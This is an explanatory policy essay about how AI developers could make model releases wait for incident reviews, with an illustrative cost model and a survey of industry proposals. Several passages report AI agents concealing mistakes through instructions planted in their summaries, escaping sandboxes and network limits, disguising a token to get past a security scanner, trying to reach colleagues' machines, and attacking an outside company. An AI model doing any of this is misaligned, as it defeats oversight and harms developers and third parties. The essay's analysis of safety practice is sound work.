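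OpenAI published six incidents with the framework, and two of them show what the targets might change. In one, several copies of the GPT-5.6 models hid mistakes or other bad behaviour from the user during training by putting instructions into their summaries (notes a model makes so that it can continue a long task). OpenAI discovered this on 9 July, the day it released GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the six-day target would have made it public only on 17 July, after the launch, and OpenAI took 69 days to publish it.

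The other case involved an unreleased model from Astra's family. On 9 August OpenAI discovered that the model had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 of its summaries, including directions to ignore messages from the developer. If the 12-day target had existed and run from discovery, OpenAI would have published the case around 25 August, nine days before it released Astra. It published 13 days after the release instead.

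Outsiders would have had nine days to ask whether Astra did the same thing. OpenAI could still have launched without answering, because the framework puts no condition on a release.

### What OpenAI requires before training and release

On 28 September, eight days after an agent in training got past its network limits, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a full argument, backed by evidence, about the risks of going ahead. OpenAI calls the safety case "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make one as rigorous for AI.

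One of the three parts of the guidelines covers investigating misalignment incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a recommendation to keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards, which would help any such investigation. The investigators of the July breach had no guarantee that the agents' message board was unaltered. OpenAI also recommends an alert that reaches someone on call and automatically pauses the affected run.

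However, the guidelines cover only RL training. A developer that followed them after an incident might have to justify every further day of training its next model, but not the launch of a model it had already trained. In the 2026 incidents, the guidelines would not have covered several of the most important decisions, including Anthropic's release of Opus 5 on the day it identified three breaches.

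OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees, and release to customers, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. Reviewers consider whether the model's alignment, the monitoring and the security barriers are together good enough for the access the model will have. They can demand more evidence when the pressure to release is greatest.

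How much this restrains a launch depends on who can block it. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, "may" review these decisions and that a board committee may oversee them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group only makes recommendations. The company's leadership, which is responsible for the launch, can reject them, and outsiders have no vote.

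OpenAI has nevertheless stopped work after incidents when no rule forced it to. It disclosed in November that the halt after the September incident had lasted 11 days. It had promised to resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. That condition requires OpenAI to verify a fix, which is demanding if staff test the fix well, but it doesn't require the company to explain why the agent looked for a way out.

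There is also evidence that OpenAI carried out some of its August plans. By November, it had its strongest models continuously trying to reach the internet, escape their test environments and contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from, as it had promised. It had also built a control that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. In July, responders needed about five and a half hours after an alert to begin stopping the tests.

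### Other developers' policies

OpenAI's competitors also base release decisions on risk rather than on whether a review is finished. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. An incident could show that a safeguard was insufficient, but each developer would decide for itself whether it did.

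Anthropic has since weakened its commitment. Semafor reported in February 2026 that, under its new policy, the company would no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The requirement to pause therefore depends on Anthropic's competitive position, which is unrelated to the incident. If a rival were level with Anthropic, the policy would not require it to stop, however serious the unanswered question. Anthropic announced a delay to its training in November, so it may be more cautious in practice than its policy requires.

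### GovAI's proposals and the case against them

GovAI argues that existing rules do not reliably get incidents reported, independently investigated or used to improve safety elsewhere. It notes that the public learned of the recent cases through independent researchers, government testers, the companies that agents had attacked, and the developers' own announcements, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It recommends that lawmakers:

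- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
- make it easier to trace an agent to its developer
- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for developers that report early and candidly
- make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

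Most of these seven match something that went wrong in 2026. Hugging Face had to disclose an attack without knowing who was behind it, and the outside investigators at OpenAI began with records that omitted most of the activity. None of the seven would force a developer to delay a launch. But a regulator that followed up on fixes could find out before the next release whether the developer had made them, which only the developer knows at present.

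One objection to mandatory investigations is their cost. Even the narrow August investigation at OpenAI was expensive, and a full one of the kind METR has proposed would probably cost much more. There also aren't enough experienced investigators to cover every case. The Mitiga executive counted roughly 30 cases disclosed by four developers between July and October, and he thinks the true number is over 80. GovAI's proposal avoids most of this problem by limiting investigations to serious cases, though lawmakers would have to set the threshold lower than California's to include the Hugging Face breach.

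Developers also have secrets to protect, including training methods and unrepaired security flaws. Recent agreements suggest that this problem is manageable. In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems to assess its safeguards, though not to investigate a particular incident. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

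The term about employees would seriously limit a post-incident review. Investigators learn from interviews what staff knew and why they made their decisions, and there may be no other record of this. If a company can withhold confirmation, readers learn that something is missing but not what it is.

Legal exposure is the hardest objection to answer, because it could make reviews worse as well as more expensive. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general cited the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", even though the breach had been too minor to require a report to the state.

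The National Law Review article recommends that, where appropriate, companies run investigations and reports under a lawyer's direction so that they can keep them confidential in court. This is reasonable legal advice, but it makes it harder to hold a blameless review and share the findings. GovAI's safe harbour is meant to solve this problem. To be fair to victims, it would have to protect candid reporting without excusing the harm itself, which will be difficult to draft.

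OpenAI's position on compulsory rules is mixed. In a policy proposal on international standards, it supported common definitions and thresholds for reporting incidents but stressed that these would not automatically create mandatory reviews before a release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Yet on 30 November it proposed that developers across the industry demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. A developer that waits alone can lose customers to one that doesn't, and voluntary rules let each company decide whether to take that risk.

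## How can a release be made to wait for the review, and when is waiting worth it?

A developer can make a release wait by writing down the condition for release before any incident happens and giving someone outside the product team the power to enforce it. It can shorten the wait by first answering the questions that could block the launch, by keeping records and investigators ready, and by releasing to a few users at first. Waiting is worth it as long as another day of review prevents more expected harm than the delay causes.

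### A condition written before the incident

Staff can agree on a release condition most easily when no launch is at risk, because nobody yet knows whose product it will delay. The condition must specify what triggers it, which releases it covers, what evidence lifts it and who decides. For example, if an agent has acted outside the systems its developer authorised, the condition might block the release of any model trained on the same tasks or tested on the same machines. The block would lift once testers had put the new model in the same situation, engineers had tried and failed to get past the repaired barrier, and the head of safety had accepted the evidence in writing.

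In February 2025, Anthropic relied on a release condition it had written in advance. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, safety staff warned Dario Amodei that the soon-to-launch Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. Anthropic's policy already called for adding protections to a model that dangerous or, if that took too long, weakening or postponing it. After almost a week of tests, staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The concern was about a model's abilities rather than an incident, but the case shows how a written policy can help a developer answer a safety question before launch.

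Managers can avoid triggering a delay by reclassifying the event, as NASA did when it labeled the Atlantis foam loss an "action". They can argue about whether something was a "serious incident", so a better trigger is one that anyone can check, such as an agent reaching a system that isn't on an approved list.

The developer can also rewrite the condition, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause. A developer could make this harder by having changes take effect only after the next launch.

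The hardest failure to prevent is that a release condition can discourage developers from looking for breaches. If a developer searches its records and finds one, it has to accept a launch delay that it could have avoided by not searching.

### Google's error budget

Google's software teams have an almost automatic way to stop releases. They first set a reliability target for a service. In Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a Google speaker explains that 100% is the wrong target for nearly everything, because each further gain costs much more and benefits users little. A target of 99.9% allows 43 minutes of downtime a month, which engineers call the error budget.

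*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes when the team running an imaginary online game must halt releases. The game receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, so a target of 99.9% successful requests gives it a budget of 1,000 errors. If errors over the past four weeks exceed that budget, the team halts all releases except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs until the game meets its target again.

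*Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) tests such a policy on hypothetical cases in which everyday errors use half the budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 errors over four weeks, and a faulty release causes 600 errors in one afternoon on top of the everyday 500. The total reaches 1,100 and releases stop. If nothing else changes, the freeze lasts four weeks, until that afternoon drops out of the count. If the team halves the everyday errors at once, the total is back to 1,000 in about 11 days, so the team can resume releases sooner by making the service more reliable.

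The team has already agreed to the number, so nobody has to persuade a manager to delay a launch. If people disagree about the calculation, the chief technology officer decides. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a last resort and suggests that teams first shift some of their time from new features to reliability.

Thurgood's policy also requires a post-mortem when one incident uses more than 20% of the budget, as the faulty release did. But the freeze ends when the count recovers, whether or not the team has finished the post-mortem, so even this policy doesn't strictly make a release wait for a review.

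Error budgets work badly for rare, severe AI incidents. They require a number of failures that everyone can accept, and there is no sensible number to set for break-ins at other companies. If the budget were zero, one break-in would freeze releases for four weeks and then drop out of the count, even though a model doesn't lose a learned habit in that time.

Rare events are also hard to measure because a team sees so few of them. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 runs, a developer that watches 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000.

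One of Thurgood's exemptions would be particularly harmful at an AI developer. It lets a team keep working on new features if the errors came from load tests or from people testing the service's security. That is reasonable for a game, but most of the AI incidents of 2026 happened during tests, so a developer that copied this policy word for word could have excused nearly all of them.

An AI developer could still use a budget for milder, more frequent events, such as blocked attempts to leave a test environment. If the number of attempts per 10,000 runs rose above an agreed level, releases would stop until staff knew why. This would give staff a reason to count fewer events as attempts, so someone with no stake in the launch should do the counting.

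### A quick first review and a slower second one

Explaining how training produced a behaviour can take months, and few developers would hold every release for that long. Developers can instead split the review into two stages. The first covers only the questions that could block the release, and the release waits until it is finished. The second looks for deeper causes and continues after the launch.

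To decide whether a question must be answered before release, reviewers can ask whether any plausible answer would change the decision to release. If the new model is related to the one in the incident, they need to know whether it behaves the same way in the same situation, whether the repaired safeguard works and whether the monitors would now raise an alarm. They also need to know whether the people approving the release have seen every unresolved warning.

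Reviewers can usually wait until the second stage to ask which training run caused the behaviour, because if the new model misbehaves in the tests, the launch has to be delayed whatever the cause. If the tests are ambiguous, or the model often remarks that someone is testing it, its behaviour is weaker evidence, and reviewers may have to ask about training in the first stage.

Under this arrangement, the developer may never finish the second stage. After the launch, the specialists start preparing the next model, and the quick explanation becomes the accepted one. This could easily have happened with Anthropic's July account of its breaches. The second stage therefore needs its own owner and deadline, and the developer should decide in advance which findings would make it restrict or withdraw the released model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the developer has to answer the deeper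 questions before releasing one.

### Who can stop the launch?

A manager who has spent months preparing the launch is badly placed to judge whether the evidence is good enough. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a precedent. Pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, and people died as a result.

A person outside the product team helps only if they have the power to block a launch, because company leaders can overrule an adviser who is right. Someone who can block a launch only by objecting may miss the chance during a busy week, so it is safer to require their written approval before the launch. They also need to report to people whose bonuses and reputations don't depend on the launch date, such as a board committee.

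Hiring an outside company doesn't guarantee independence. The Decoder describes a proposal by Anthropic to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a developer picks the most lenient auditor. A separate system would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, and at least one evaluator would have no financial ties to the developer. Yet The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A contract that large gives Accenture a reason to keep its client satisfied, even if its staff are honest.

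Developers can at least arrange access for outside reviewers before an incident happens. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Evaluators who already know the systems and can read the logs could start work on the day of an incident, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face breach spent much of August waiting for records.

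thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the developers have not fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that tests and audits have enough "teeth". Embedded evaluators can speed up a review considerably, but unless they can also block a launch, they can only warn the people who decide.

### Bringing a model back in stages

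A developer can also release a model to a few users, or hold back its riskiest features, while the review continues. OpenAI did this with Astra's advanced cyber abilities. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk doubts research will slow down but thinks companies could keep new capabilities out of public products.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company returned a model to internal use in stages. A few employees had been using the new model, which could work on one problem for very long periods. It had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, but its persistence also led it to get round restrictions. In one test, staff told it to post its results only on Slack. The test's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, so the model spent an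 hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them there. In another task, it disguised a login token to get past a security scanner while trying to recover other participants' private solutions.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the new model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that each look harmless can together lead to a forbidden result. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to review it.

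Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention.

Other developers would do well to follow the same order: pause, change the model and its safeguards, test them on the original failures, then return to a small group. The evidence that this process worked is weaker. OpenAI gives no figures for the replay, which was small and used the same failures that OpenAI had designed the safeguards to address. OpenAI also graded the severity of the misses itself. In one, the model tried without good reason to access other employees' machines. The attempt failed, but a stricter reviewer might not have called it minor.

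OpenAI published this account on the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and the account does not mention the attack. A staged return protects only the uses it covers, and this one did not cover the agents in OpenAI's research tests.

Limits on public access would have done little about most of the 2026 incidents, because they began before any customer had the model. Anthropic has since introduced a limit on internal use. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

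Some harm is also permanent. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same competition cite it. The spread of that post was harmless, but a leaked password spreads the same way.

### How many days? An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows what should determine how long a release waits. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real launch.

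Let *p* be the chance that the new model has a hidden fault that should block its release, and *L* the loss if the developer releases it with that fault. Each day of delay costs *c*. If a fault exists, reviewers need 20 days on average to find it, and they are equally likely to find it on any day that it is still hidden. The chance that they have missed it after *t* days is then e^(−t/20), which is about 37% after 20 days. The expected cost of waiting *t* days is:

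ct + pLe^(−t/20)

The first term grows with every day of delay, and the second shrinks as the review gets more chances to find the fault. One more day reduces the expected loss by about (pL/20)e^(−t/20). The total is lowest when that saving has fallen to *c*, which gives:

t = 20 ln(pL/20c), or zero if that is negative

If *p* = 0.2 and *L* = 500c, releasing immediately has an expected cost of 100c. If a day's delay costs $10 million, *L* is $5 billion. The first day of review saves about 5c and costs c, so it is worthwhile. The saving from each further day falls to c after about 32 days. By then the developer has spent 32c on delay and still faces an expected loss of 20c. The total is 52c, about half the cost of releasing immediately.

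With *L* = 100c, the first day of waiting saves slightly less than it costs, and the best wait is zero. The table shows how the best wait changes under other assumptions.

| Chance of a fault | Loss | Average time to find it | Best wait | Chance of releasing the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 100c | 20 days | 0 days | 20% |
| 20% | 500c | 20 days | 32 days | 4% |
| 20% | 5,000c | 20 days | 78 days | 0.4% |
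| 10% | 500c | 20 days | 18 days | 4% |
| 20% | 500c | 10 days | 23 days | 2% |
| 20% | 500c | 100 days | 0 days | 20% |

Preparation looks very valuable here because a developer that can find a fault in 10 days instead of 20 waits nine days less and halves the chance of releasing a model with that fault.

The last row shows how managers could misuse the formula. If a review is very slow, each extra day of waiting achieves little, so by the formula it is best to release at once, even though the fault is as likely and as harmful as before. Managers who understaffed a review could then cite its slowness as a reason not to wait. The better response is to speed up the review or limit the release.

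The model leaves out several other things that matter.

- **Who pays.** Much of the loss may fall on outsiders. If the developer would bear only a fifth of a loss of 500c, it sees a loss of 100c and doesn't wait at all, although 32 days would be best for everyone together.
- **Repair.** The model treats a fault as harmless once reviewers have found it. In reality someone has to fix it and verify the fix.
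- **Uneven progress.** Reviewers find easy faults first, and they slow down if the launch takes their specialists away.
- **Changing costs.** A delay of one day may cost almost nothing, while missing a major customer's deadline may cost a great deal.
- **Partial release.** The developer can only wait or release fully.

Nobody will know *p* or *L* precisely either. Making the loss ten times larger adds 46 days to the wait, so the formula can't settle whether to wait 30 days or 35. It is more useful when one manager wants to launch tomorrow and another wants to wait a month, because they can use it to work out whether they disagree about the chance of a fault, the loss it would cause or the speed of the review.

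### The case against waiting

**The new model may be safer.** Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's own tests, and each day without Astra kept customers on Sol. This is a strong argument against waiting when the evidence is good, and in the model it makes each day of delay worse. But the developer can limit what the old model does in the meantime, and it has to check that the new model is also safer in situations it wasn't trained for. Astra did worse than Sol in the UK government's simulation.

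**Delaying a launch may also delay fixes that ship with it.** Google's policy allows security fixes during a freeze. An AI developer can similarly add a new monitor or filter to the model already in use. A change in training is harder to separate from the launch, because it may exist only in the new model. Releasing that model to a small group first would give some users the fix while limiting how many are affected if the model has problems.

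Rivals may not wait while a developer delays a release. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training its first Claude chatbot and held it back for more safety tests. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Time's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the delay likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei had wanted to avoid starting a race, but one began anyway. He told the magazine he suspected he had made the right choice but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

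A later delay suggests that waiting can cost a company less once it has an established product. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would postpone training its next model, its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Share prices move for many reasons, and one day's rise shows little about long-term costs. Amodei also called six weeks "substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A one-week first review is much easier to accommodate.

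**A review can always be extended, because there is always another test to run.** In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months, fearing spam and propaganda. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* recalls that OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse" during the staged release, and that critics now cite the episode to argue that developers exaggerate dangers. Misuse might have been greater if OpenAI had released everything at once, so the episode doesn't prove the critics right. But they have a point about open-ended caution. Each time a review team asks for more days, it should have to name the unanswered question and set a new date. It should stop when another day is unlikely to change the decision.

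### Would it help if everyone waited?

The argument about rivals is the hardest for one company to answer alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all slowed down. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

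In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made the fullest case that September for slowing down. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face breach had shown how a large group of agents could turn against outsiders. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

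Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He compared studying alignment in the models of that period to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers can study these faults directly. He believes an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. If developers coordinated, they could take that time without losing customers to one another.

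He proposed three steps: embedding evaluators at every frontier developer, setting common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and reaching agreements with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He used "pacing" to mean giving developers enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training.

Many critics suspect Anthropic of self-interest. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) says the plan would raise rivals' costs, because a burden Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage once governments impose it on everyone. It also objects that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not explain his forecast of six to 12 months. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of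 its rivals when Amodei proposed slowing down.

These critics are right that Anthropic could benefit, so the leading companies shouldn't write the rules themselves. But that doesn't show that reviews are unnecessary. The July breach happened with existing models, so the case for reviewing it doesn't depend on the forecast.

Antitrust law also makes private coordination difficult, because competitors that agree on when to release products may be breaking it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". A law that binds each developer separately would make such an agreement unnecessary. Amodei himself calls regulation the most effective method, because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlines such a law, which includes risk assessments,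 outside testing and limits on letting AI systems improve themselves.

Others doubt that companies need to be forced. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong reasons to make their systems safe, and cites Meta's delay of its Muse model. But his argument holds only partly in the illustrative model, where a developer has a reason to avoid losses it would pay for but much less reason to avoid those that fall on a company its agents attack.

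President Trump objects that slowing down would help China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the newspaper China Daily sees the plan as an attempt to hold China back and says a global framework without China is "not quite global". Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months at most. A year's slowdown could use up all of that lead, while a six-week review would use about a tenth to a quarter of it.

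Some people think pacing is far too weak. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants an indefinite international ban on building more powerful systems. If he is right about the danger, no review of a single incident could justify the next release.

A common rule about incidents could be much narrower than Amodei's plan. A regulator could require any developer that has had a serious incident to finish a first-stage review before releasing a related model. Small companies without incidents would face no delay, and nobody would have to agree on a safe speed for the whole industry. The rule would also protect a developer that wants to wait, because a rival with a similar incident would have to wait too.

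The rule would still reward a developer for not finding its incidents. Regulators could reduce that advantage by requiring every developer to search its records on a fixed schedule and having embedded evaluators report what they find. Anthropic's first search missed a breach even though the company wanted to find any breaches, so a developer that would rather find nothing could easily run a search that looks thorough but misses the worst cases.
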